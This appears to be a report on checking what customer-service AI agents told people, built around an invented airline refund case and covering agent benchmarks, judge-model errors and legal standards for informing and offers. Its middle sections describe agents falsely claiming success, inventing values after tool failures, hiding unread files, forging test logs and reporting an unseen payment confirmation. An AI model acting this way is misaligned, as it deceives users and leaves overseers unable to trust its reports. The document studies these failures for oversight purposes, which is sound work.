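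Annotators may agree much less on unfamiliar conversations. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) contains students' conversations with ChatGPT during a course on artificial intelligence. Two annotators compared their disagreements and revised the instructions until they reached a kappa of 0.91 on the broad labels. When two more people labelled the same utterances from the finished instructions, the average kappa among the four was 0.74. On new utterances that the four had not discussed, it was 0.58, the same as a language model's average agreement with them. An airline that tests its labels only on the conversations it used to write the instructions will overestimate how well the labels work.

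The result was less encouraging in *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group discussions about chess puzzles, where Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same function label as the human annotation for 57.6% of 7,667 utterances (a kappa of 0.51). The researchers concluded that the model could assist trained annotators but not replace them. A stronger model might do better, but no model can match every annotator on utterances that the annotators label differently.

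Average agreement can also be high even when annotators apply one label unreliably. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), agreement was nearly perfect for some categories of speech act and close to zero for others. An airline that needs to recognise acceptances should calculate kappa separately for the acceptance label.

### How the Among Us study coded free talk

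*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* is a rare large-scale attempt to classify free dialogue between language-model agents. The agents, all running on Llama 3.2, played 1,100 games in which most players try to identify hidden impostors and vote them out. The researchers had Gemini, ChatGPT and two people each sort 50 utterances from the players' meetings into the five traditional classes of speech act. The two people agreed on 72% of them, and Gemini agreed with people equally often, so the researchers used Gemini to label all 34,882 utterances.

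In the reported results, 98% of the utterances were directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Representatives, which present something as true, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what the others said.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the test on 50 utterances. If Gemini labelled 98% of the sample, or 49 utterances, as directives, then a person who agreed with it on 36 of the 50 must have put at least 13 of those 49 in another class. That is about a quarter of the sample, whereas Gemini put only 2% of the full set in other classes. The sample is small, and Gemini may have labelled it differently from the full set, but the 98% probably reflects how Gemini labels utterances as well as what the players said.

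The researchers also ran Gemini on the full set three times. All three labels matched for only 40.9% of utterances, and two of the three matched for another 58.8%. If every run had labelled 98% of utterances as directives, all three labels would have matched at least 94% of the time, so at least one run must have produced a very different mix of labels. The researchers call this variation minor. It may be tolerable for comparing groups of players, but an overseer can't base a decision about one passenger on a label that changes this often between runs.

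Allowing only one label per utterance may be part of the problem. The study's example of a representative, "I saw Red in Storage right before the report", is also a way to get Red voted out. An overseer can instead ask a separate question about each act, such as "Did the agent state the fee?" and "Did the passenger accept the voucher?".

### Text search, human readers and judge models

An overseer can check what an agent communicated by searching the conversation for required text, or by having a person or a judge model read it. A judge model is a language model that decides whether a condition was met.

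| Method | Where it works well | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Exact figures and reference numbers | Accepts "it isn't $90"; rejects "ninety dollars" |
| Human reader | Hedged, indirect or unusual wording | Readers disagree, and reading takes time |
| Judge model | The same wording, in large volumes | Verdicts vary between runs; a fluent but false report may persuade it |

The best-known tests of customer-service agents combine these methods. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses tools to change a shop's or airline's database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one and, if the task requires it, searches the agent's replies for information such as a price.

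The successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, list five kinds of check. The examples here apply them to the invented airline case:

| Check | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final database | The booking is cancelled |
| Status assertion | One condition in the final state | The voucher is active |
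| Action matching | Whether the expected tool calls occurred | The log contains the cancellation call |
| Communication check | Required text in the agent's messages | "90" appears |
| Natural-language assertion | A condition on the conversation, described in words | "The agent stated the fee before asking to go ahead" |

Only two of the five checks, the communication check and the natural-language assertion, examine what the agent told the customer. Each task uses some of the five, and the telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state, such as whether the phone has service. An agent that restores the service therefore passes even if everything it told the customer was wrong. An agent that cancels a booking without asking leaves the same database as one that asks first, so a high score on database checks isn't evidence that the agent obtains consent.

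The simulated customers are another source of error. Barres and colleagues report that the customer simulator had an error rate of 40% in the retail tasks, including 12% with critical errors. In the telecom tasks, where the tools limit what the simulator can do, the error rate was 16%, including 6% with critical errors.

### The silent agent and the $708 answer

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct final database for these tasks is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

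A good agent would have told the customer that the change wasn't possible. An agent that said nothing got the same score, because the benchmark counted the absence of a tool call as a refusal. An overseer would make the same mistake by concluding from an unchanged booking that the agent had explained the rules.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error in a τ²-bench task. A customer asked to cancel two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The final database was right and all five expected tool calls were in the log, but the agent failed the task because its reply did not contain "1628". That total, from the answer key, mistakenly included the flights that the customer was cancelling.

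A more flexible check, such as a judge model that accepted "$1,628", "1628 dollars" or any other wording of that amount, would still have rejected $708 because the answer key itself was wrong. Such errors are common in the original airline tasks. A Princeton leaderboard, *Benchmark*, lists known faults in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a text search handle negation, so that "there is no $90 fee" doesn't count as stating the fee. The search also shouldn't reward an agent for listing every possible answer, or accept answers that are easy to guess. For judge models, they ask for evidence of accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and for resistance to text designed to manipulate the verdict. In the invented case, the agent's report that the passenger "agreed" could sway a judge, so the overseer should leave it out of what the judge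 reads.

### The current version of τ-bench

Sierra released the current version, τ³-bench, on 18 March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, it corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in the airline, retail and telecom sets, many of which outside auditors had found. It also adds banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Sierra scores the banking tasks by the changes to the database, so an agent can't pass just by sounding convincing. However, the score also doesn't measure whether the agent informed the customer of anything.

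The new voice tests are closer to the problem of deciding what an "ok" meant, because simulated callers interrupt, speak over background noise and say "uh-huh" while the agent is still talking. In ISO's terms, that "uh-huh" is usually feedback, not acceptance. In one kind of failure, a caller says "yes" to confirm a cancellation, but noise drowns it out and the agent keeps asking. A transcript made from the audio the agent received might not contain that "yes", so an overseer of voice calls needs the recording as well as the transcript.

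### What the 2026 audit found

Vaghasiya and colleagues compared the official verdicts of four benchmarks for tool-using agents with the judgments of three experts, who read the full logs. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of 496 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it judges | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database and language checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
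| MCP-Atlas | Judge model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and final state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Neither programs nor judge models were clearly better. In eight of the 11 errors in τ²-bench, the benchmark failed an agent that had succeeded, and in the other three it passed an agent that had failed. In one of these, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without starting the return. The database stayed the same, and the benchmark recorded a success.

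Scores on LiveMCPBench also varied widely, from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 runs with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. The judging varied because the benchmark uses one model call to write new criteria for each task and another to apply them. The agent also repeated the tasks in every run, so its own behaviour contributed to the spread. To measure how much the judge contributed, an overseer can give it the same logs several times, with fixed criteria, and count how often its verdict changes.

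The researchers' remedy is to check facts with a program first and use a judge model only for questions of language. In their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, a program checks whether the required changes took place. The judge then assesses matters such as whether the agent's confirmation to the user was adequate, but it can't overturn a failed check. The verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%) and were too strict in the other 19.

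This is good evidence for checking facts by program but weak evidence about the judge. Of the 420 attempts, 348 passed the program's checks and 346 passed overall, so the judge can account for only two of the failures. The 95.5% is also hard to compare with the other rates because, as the researchers acknowledge, the tasks differed from those in the other benchmarks.

An airline could apply the same order of work to each cancellation:

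1. A program finds the time of the cancellation and the passenger's last reply before it. If there was no reply, it flags the case.
2. The program compares each figure in the agent's message with the tool result, and flags any mismatch.
3. A judge model reads the message and the reply. It chooses "accepted the refund", "accepted the voucher", "accepted neither" or "unclear", and quotes the words it relied on.
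4. The program checks that the quoted words are in the log.
5. A person reads every case marked "accepted neither" or "unclear".

The invented log would pass the program's checks if the fare tool had returned $90. A good judge should then mark the "ok" as "unclear".

### How often judge models raise false alarms

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had people grade judge models' criticisms of other agents. The judges read retail conversations from τ-bench, along with some coding tasks, and flagged each step they thought contained an error. Three professional annotators then decided whether each flag was correct, identified a real error for the wrong reason, or should not have been there. About 88% of the strongest judge's flags identified a real error, but only about 65% also had a sound explanation. An overseer should therefore use flags to decide what to read, and check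 a flag's explanation before copying it into a finding.

On the retail conversations, more reasoning reduced GPT-OSS-120B's false alarms from 42% of its flags at the low reasoning setting to 16% at the high setting. A judge can also have few false alarms because it flags only the obvious cases. Only 11% of Qwen3's flags were mistaken, but it identified 182 real errors, compared with 314 for GPT-OSS-120B at the high setting.

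The annotators read only conversations in which a judge had flagged something, so the study can't show how many errors all the judges missed. An airline that reviews only flagged cases likewise can't tell how many errors went unflagged.

### A worked example with 1,000 cancellations

In a hypothetical month, an airline's agent cancels 1,000 bookings, 30 of them without the passenger's consent. A judge model flags 90% of these 30 cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other 970.

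| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Consent | 49 | 921 | 970 |
| Total | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

Only 27 of the 76 flags (36%) are correct. The judge rarely flags a passenger who consented, but so many passengers consented that they still account for most of the flags. The share of correct flags depends on how common missing consent is. With the same judge, it would be 89% if 300 passengers had not consented and about 5% if only three had not.

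Overall accuracy is misleading here because this judge classifies 95% of the cancellations correctly, while a judge that never flagged anything would classify 97% correctly.

The flags still save a lot of work. The experts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each task. At that rate, reading the 76 flagged cases would take about 14 hours, and reading all 1,000 would take about 180. But after reading the flagged cases, the airline knows of only 27 without consent, and it can't tell from these cases whether the judge missed three others or 30.

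To find out how many cases the judge missed, somebody has to read a random sample of the 924 unflagged cases. If one case in a sample of 300 lacked consent, the best estimate would be about three missed cases (924 ÷ 300), which implies that the judge caught 27 of 30, or 90%. If one case in a sample of 100 lacked consent, the estimate would be about nine missed cases, and the catch rate would fall to 75%. Both estimates would be very rough because each is based on a single case.

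Most small samples will contain no missed cases, which is easy to misread as proof that the judge missed none.

| Unflagged cases read | Chance of finding at least one of the three missed | Missed cases still plausible if the sample is clean | Lowest plausible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | Up to 25 | 52% |
| 300 | 69% | Up to 7 | 79% |
| 600 | 96% | Up to 2 | 93% |

A number of missed cases is "plausible" here if a sample would still come out clean more than 5% of the time with that many misses. After a clean sample of 100, the airline can say that the judge probably catches more than half of the cancellations made without consent, but not that it catches 90% of them. The airline can narrow the range by combining samples from several months, as long as the judge, the agent and the kinds of conversation stay much the same.

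The readers should see flagged and unflagged cases mixed together, without the judge's verdicts, so a flag doesn't influence how they read an ambiguous "ok". Two people should read at least some of the cases independently. If they can't agree whether a passenger consented, the airline should count the case as unclear and ask the passenger what she meant.

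## Checking that the agent informed someone

Suppose the overseer has decided that "Cancelling costs $90" stated the fee. The overseer then checks five conditions to find out whether the agent informed the passenger of it.

| Condition | What to check | How it could fail in the invented airline case |
|---|---|---|
| The content is true | The fare rules in force when the agent wrote | The fee was $120 |
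| The agent had grounds for it | A lookup for this booking, before the message, that returned this figure | The agent writes "$90" to everyone |
| Nothing material is missing | What a sensible passenger would want to know before deciding | The voucher expires in a month, and the agent didn't mention it |
| It reached the right person in time | The account, the time of display and the time of the cancellation | The message appeared after the agent had cancelled |
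| She could understand it, and did | The language, the format and the content of her reply | Her only reply is "ok" |

The condition about grounds concerns the agent's conduct, since a passenger can learn the right fee from a lucky guess.

Missing information is material if it could reasonably have changed her decision. Without that limit, an agent could satisfy the third condition by pasting in 40 pages of fare rules, and she would probably learn nothing.

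### Informing, telling, disclosing and publishing

People use these words loosely, but an overseer needs different evidence for each.

| Act | What has to happen | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | The airline makes the information available to anyone who looks | The fee is on its website |
| Disclosing | The airline makes it available to a particular person, often because a rule requires it | The fee is in the terms attached to her booking |
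| Telling | She receives a statement and recognises it as one | She reads "Cancelling costs $90", but the fee is $120 |
| Informing | She receives and understands a true statement, with nothing material missing | She reads "$90", which is correct, and realises that it comes out of her refund |

The passenger doesn't have to believe the statement for the agent to have informed her, since uptake doesn't require belief. The statement must be true, though Singh's definitions don't require this. His definitions are better for working out what the airline owes, but an overseer who wants to know whether the passenger learned the fee should record a false statement as telling rather than informing.

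Contracts and laws often require only disclosure, so an overseer who finds that the airline met that duty should record "disclosed", not "informed".

### False claims of success

An agent can state the fee correctly and then wrongly tell the passenger that her refund is on its way. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. The benchmark's checks had marked 1,730 of the runs as failures. Advani used text patterns to sort the final messages of these failed runs into claims of completion, admissions of failure and ambiguous cases.

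| Tasks | Runs | Failures | Failures with a false claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

The last column gives shares of failed runs. As a share of all airline runs, false success comes to about 10%.

The simulated telecom customers had tools of their own and could see whether their phones worked, which may explain the much lower rate. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one set of tasks in which customers have their own tools. It is still a good reason for an airline to show passengers the live status of their booking next to the chat.

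Some of these false successes may be errors in the benchmark. If the answer key was wrong, as it was for the $708 answer in the last section, an agent that truthfully reported finishing its task would count as a false success. A run can also fail because of one mistake even though the final message truthfully reports a different action. But the ambiguous messages, which made up 17% of the airline failures, could contain more false claims.

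Advani also gave a sample of the runs to five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score was the chance that a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Current models may do better. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but at most 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. For a refund, the overseer can avoid the problem by checking the payment system.

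On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, coding agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that Advani analysed. The models were much older, and Advani left out runs in which the agent recorded no status, so this figure is weak evidence about current customer-service agents.

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes found similar claims when they tested agents on 12 everyday tasks. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe an agent that wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, although its tool call contained no attachment. Another agent, which was booking flights, clicked "Pay", didn't check the page that followed, and reported seeing a message that the payment was complete. It then added two flights to the user's calendar as confirmed.

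The agent created those calendar entries from its own unverified claim, so an overseer shouldn't treat them as evidence of the booking. Evidence that an action took place should come from a record that the agent can't fill in by itself, such as the airline's record of the reservation.

### Values that the tool never returned

A lookup in the log does not prove that the agent had grounds, because the lookup may have returned nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when this happens. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as an account balance, that a model could get only from a tool, then forced the model to call the tool and made sure the result was unusable.

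A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value that the result didn't support, or if it declined with an invented reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. The main analysis covers 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer. With a prompt like those companies use, the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded dishonestly to 14.1% of them. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

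| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| "ok", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| "ok", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "ok", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An explicit error or timeout | 0% |

The overall rate ranged from about 10% to 25% across the tested prompts. The standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, produced the highest rate, but it was tested in a simpler set-up than the others.

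One added instruction required the model to begin its answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose the second whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. This cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Instructions that only told the model to verify the result left the rate at 4.5% to 6.5%, which suggests that giving the model an explicit alternative to answering helps. The status instruction worked less well with CrewAI's prompt, where it cut the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on a held-out set of requests.

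An airline's software could read the status line and hold back any answer marked "FAILED". However, every result in the experiment was unusable, so we don't know how often the instruction would make an agent reject a usable one. The tools were simulated, and the main results come from one fairly old model. Three other models showed the same pattern under some of the prompts, with higher rates in the smaller models.

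The overseer should find the figure in the tool result and ignore the "ok" above it. A signed receipt would prove that the tool returned "[REDACTED]", but it wouldn't stop the agent from writing "$90".

### OverclaimBench and what agents leave out

An agent can also mislead by not mentioning what it didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures this with OverclaimBench, in which agents review a set of files and write a one-page brief. The agent's instructions include reporting how it scoped the review.

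| Scenario | Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Find the main risks in a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | Assess the security of an infrastructure set-up | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | Decide whether a payments service is ready to ship | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning | Choose a software team's next tasks from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

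The researchers didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and they checked that each set of files would fit in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models.

They measured coverage from the log:

1. Before the runs, software finds every line that appears in only one file of the scenario.
2. During a run, it collects everything that the tools return to the agent and to any helper agents.
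3. It counts a file as touched if at least one of that file's unique lines appears in a tool result. A filename or a command to open the file is not enough.
4. A judge model gets the agent's final report and the list of untouched files. It decides whether the report falsely claims a complete review, admits the gap or leaves it undisclosed.

You can check an agent's report without working out what the agent intended. If it reports that it read all 240 proofs, but its tool results contain no line from 30 of them, the report is false.

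Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, 20 for each model and scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, and didn't disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, and claimed to be complete | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

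Of all runs, 67.9% were incomplete, and 80.4% of those were misleading, so 55% of all runs were both. The measure is lenient, because it counts a file as touched if the agent read just one line. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

An overseer who checks only for false statements, and not for omissions, can misjudge which model is more honest. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok-4.6 said nothing about the gap in another 66%, which Claude Opus 5 never did. In total, Grok-4.6 misled the reader in 76% of its incomplete runs and Claude Opus 5 in 59%, the lowest rate of any model.

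Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Some of this difference may come from combining scenarios of unequal difficulty. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their readers at least knew about the gap.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate part of the review to helper agents or forbade them to do so. Requiring delegation cut the number of incomplete runs from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of those runs rose from 81% to 94%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty, but it did reduce the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183.

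These rates don't apply to an airline's chat agent, because Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to demand thorough reading, mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. Simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The method transfers better. If an agent writes "I've checked all your options", the overseer can list the options in the airline's system and see which appear in the agent's tool results.

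### What users notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in Reddit posts, mostly from communities interested in coding and in running models at home. Of these, 17.3% involved some kind of misrepresentation, and 10.3% involved false reports of the agent's own actions. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents make false reports.

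Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate different failures. The failures they rated most serious were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, including false reports of actions. A passenger who believes her refund is coming has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive.

Reports from software developers have similar limits. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety incidents that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In 86 incidents, the agent claimed without support to have done something, and in 53 it forged evidence, such as test logs. An incident can fall into both groups. The labels describe what the agent wrote and don't separate lies from mistakes.

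### The right person, in time

An agent can send a correct message to the wrong person. In one test by Baek and colleagues, agents had to email new employees whose addresses were in a database. Some agents guessed an address instead of looking it up. They got the person's name right but shortened or misspelled the company's domain. A log entry with the correct name and the result "sent" would look fine to an overseer who didn't compare the address with the database.

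The message also has to arrive while the passenger can still act on it. If the message is about a cancellation fee, the overseer should check that it appeared on her screen before she replied, and that she replied before the cancellation went through.

### Common ground

The overseer can often judge from the message alone whether the passenger could have understood it. The message should be in a language she reads, work with her screen reader if she uses one, and avoid terms such as "residual fare value". To judge whether she did understand it, the overseer has to look at what she does next.

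In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people establish common ground, the information that the people in a conversation take themselves to share. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete once both believe the second person has understood it well enough for their current purposes.

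Some evidence is stronger than other evidence, as these invented replies to the fee message show:

| The passenger's reply | What it shows about the fee |
|---|---|
| "ok" | That she probably saw the message |
| "Can my sister use the voucher?" | Very little, though she has understood that there is a voucher |
| "I'd only get $330 back? That's steep" | That she has understood what cancelling costs her |

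People put in only as much effort as the situation seems to need. "Ok" is enough for a seat change, but a $90 fee for a cancellation the customer can't undo calls for more. An airline could set the standard in advance, for example by requiring a reply that mentions the fee before any cancellation that costs more than $50.

Written chat makes some of this easier because the passenger can reread the message. But the agent cannot see the frown or pause that would show a clerk at a desk that the passenger had not understood.

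Language models have tended to check understanding less often than people do. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2024) had models write some of the turns in conversations between people. The models' turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain acts such as asking for clarification or checking with a follow-up question. In a 2025 study of conversation logs, Shaikh and others found that models started a clarification a third as often as people did and made follow-up requests a sixteenth as often. Both studies tested models that are now old, so an airline would need to measure its own agent. Counting these acts also doesn't show how much the models' readers understood.

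### The teach-back method

Doctors and nurses check understanding more directly with the teach-back method. The clinician explains something and asks the patient to repeat it in their own words. If the patient gets it wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again. Clinicians present this as a test of their own explanation, so that patients don't feel examined.

Asking "Do you understand?" doesn't work nearly as well, because people often don't know they have misunderstood. Engel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 140 patients and carers after emergency department visits and found that 78% had an incomplete or mistaken understanding of at least one part of their care or instructions. These people reported any difficulty understanding only 20% of the time.

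Clinicians may seldom check whether patients have understood them. Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded doctors' visits with diabetes patients who had trouble reading health information, and the doctors checked recall or understanding for only 15 of 124 new concepts. Patients whose doctors did check had better control of their blood sugar, but the study was small and observational, so the checking may not have caused the difference.

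Randomised trials suggest that teach-back, in which patients repeat back the key points, improves understanding, though sometimes only slightly. Fink and colleagues (2010) had surgeons use it with some patients before an operation. Those patients scored about 71% on a comprehension test, against 68% for the others. Griffey and colleagues (2015) found that emergency patients with limited health literacy understood their medication, self-care and follow-up instructions better after teach-back.

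An airline's agent could use the same method in one line by asking, "To check that I've explained this clearly, how much would you get back on your card?" The answer "330" is better evidence than "ok", but the passenger, unlike a patient listening to a doctor, can copy it from the message above. The agent would do better to ask a question whose answer isn't on the screen, such as "If you take the voucher, will any money go back to your card?"

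The agent or a judge model still has to mark the answer and can make mistakes. If the passenger's own AI agent answers for her, the reply is not evidence of what she understood.

### The duty to say that it's an AI

Some duties to inform come from law. Under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, note that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the Act, left the starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Dent (2026) reported in *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* that the rules were enforceable by 3 August.

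The Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July 2026. They aren't binding, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

The Act doesn't mention agents by name, but Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that the guidelines cover any agent that can interact with a person while doing its work, for example by handling correspondence or making appointments. This is broader than the Act's own wording, which covers systems "intended" to interact with people. The duty doesn't apply to messages between machines unless they are part of a chain that ends with a person. If an airline's agent emails a hotel to cancel a passenger's room and a clerk reads the email, the clerk probably has to be told too.

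An overseer can check compliance with four questions:

1. Who is the provider? The duty falls on the company that developed the system, or had it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. This could be the airline or its supplier.
2. Was it obvious that the system was an AI? If so, the provider doesn't have to say it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the test, which is what would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in that context. A fluent chat agent called Sam would probably not pass.
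3. Did the notice come in time? Article 50(5) requires it at the latest at the first interaction, in a clear and distinguishable form. A sentence in the airline's general terms is unlikely to be enough.
4. Could the person take it in? Notices must meet EU accessibility requirements, and providers must give special consideration to children and vulnerable people, according to a summary of the guidelines by TrustArc, a privacy-software company.

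These requirements are closer to disclosing as defined above, although the Act uses the word "informed". They cover the design and timing of the notice, and do not require the provider to check that a particular passenger read or understood it. An overseer can therefore check compliance mostly from the first screen of the chat, which is much easier than checking the fee.

Neither version of the invented airline log contains such a notice. The notice may have appeared at the top of the chat window, so the airline should also keep an image of that screen.

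### The $90 fee

The original log of the invented case and the rewritten one give different answers on most of the conditions.

| Condition | Original log | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | The fare tool returned $90, which the overseer can compare with the fare rules |
| Grounds | No lookup in the log | A lookup four seconds before the message |
| Nothing material missing | No deadline for the offer and no voucher terms | A deadline, but still no voucher terms |
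| Right person, in time | "Sent", with no proof of display | Displayed in the ticket holder's session 44 seconds before the cancellation |
| Understood | "ok" | She chose the voucher from two options |

The overseer can't conclude from the original log that the agent informed the passenger of the fee. The log doesn't even prove that the agent told her, since her "ok" is weak evidence that she read the figure. A text search would pass the message because it contains "90".

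The rewritten log is much stronger, but its sentence "Cancelling costs $90" is true only if the passenger takes the refund, because the voucher is worth the full $420 she paid. She could have worked this out from the two amounts, but a clearer message would have been "You'd lose $90 if you take the refund, and nothing if you take a voucher, which you have to use within a year." The one-year limit is also invented, but if the voucher has one, the agent should mention it, because a $420 voucher she never uses is worth less to her than $330 on her card.

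She may have chosen the voucher because she understood the fee and wanted to avoid it, but her choice would look the same if she had just picked the larger number. To find out which, the airline's agent has to ask her a question before it cancels, such as whether she expects any money back on her card.

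## Checking an offer, an acceptance or a promise

A passenger who understands the $90 fee has been informed, but she has an offer only if she can complete a deal by saying yes. In contract law, a party makes an offer by showing that it is willing to make a particular deal, in such a way that the other party's acceptance completes it. If the airline still has a decision to make after she says yes, it hasn't made her an offer.

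Agents write several other things that look like offers. These examples are invented:

| Statement | Example | What happens if she says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | "You can have a $420 voucher if you cancel now. Do you want it?" | They have a deal |
| Invitation to negotiate | "Would a voucher interest you?" | They start discussing terms |
| Estimate | "A voucher for that fare usually comes to about $420" | Nothing, and the amount may change |
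| Statement of policy | "Passengers who cancel can apply for a voucher within 90 days" | Nothing until she applies |

Whether a message is an offer can depend on a few words. In the English case *Gibson v Manchester City Council* (1979), the council wrote to a tenant that it "may be prepared to sell" him his house for £2,180, and invited him to apply. He applied, but the council then changed its policy. The House of Lords held that there was no contract, because the letter was not an offer. At most, the tenant had offered to buy the house, and the council had never accepted.

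### Reading the words as the recipient would

Courts decide whether words were an offer or an acceptance by asking how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood them. Lawyers call this the objective test. A well-known example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. In December 1952, W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer were drinking in Zehmer's restaurant when Lucy offered $50,000 for Zehmer's farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. He later insisted it was a joke. Both Zehmers said he had whispered this to his wife when he asked her to sign, so that Lucy wouldn't hear.

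The court ordered the Zehmers to sell. The two men had discussed the sale for at least 40 minutes, Zehmer had rewritten the note so that his wife could sign too, and the note included a condition about the title to the land. Lucy evidently believed the deal was serious, since he arranged the next day for his brother to put up half the money. The court also found this belief reasonable. Zehmer's private intent would have mattered only if Lucy had known it.

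This is close to the public-commitment standard. An airline can't escape an offer by arguing that its language model had no intentions or different ones. But the overseer still has to consider one mental state, the recipient's knowledge. The mental-state standard would give Zehmer a much better defence. Searle excused Mr Pickwick on the same ground, although the jury in Dickens's novel awarded Mrs Bardell £750.

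The test applies equally to the passenger, so a private preference for the refund wouldn't undo a clear "the voucher, please".

### Five checks

The details vary between countries, but these checks, in this order, cover most cases:

1. The terms are definite. The message has to settle what each side gives and gets, together with any terms it refers to. "A $420 voucher for cancelling this booking" does this, and "something for your trouble" doesn't. A missing expiry date needn't be fatal if the airline's standard voucher terms supply one.
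2. The agent addressed the offer to this person. A passenger can't accept an offer that she found in somebody else's forwarded email. Advertisements are usually only invitations to buy, though a precise one can be an offer to whoever responds first.
3. The agent could commit the deployer. The overseer should compare the offer with the limits the airline set, and then ask whether the passenger could have known about those limits.
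4. The offer was still open when she accepted. It ends at its deadline, or after a reasonable time if it has none. The airline can usually withdraw it earlier, but only by a message that reaches her before she accepts.
5. The acceptance matches the offer. "Yes, if it's valid for two years" is a counteroffer, which normally ends the original offer. "Could it be valid for two years?" is only a question, and she can still accept afterwards.

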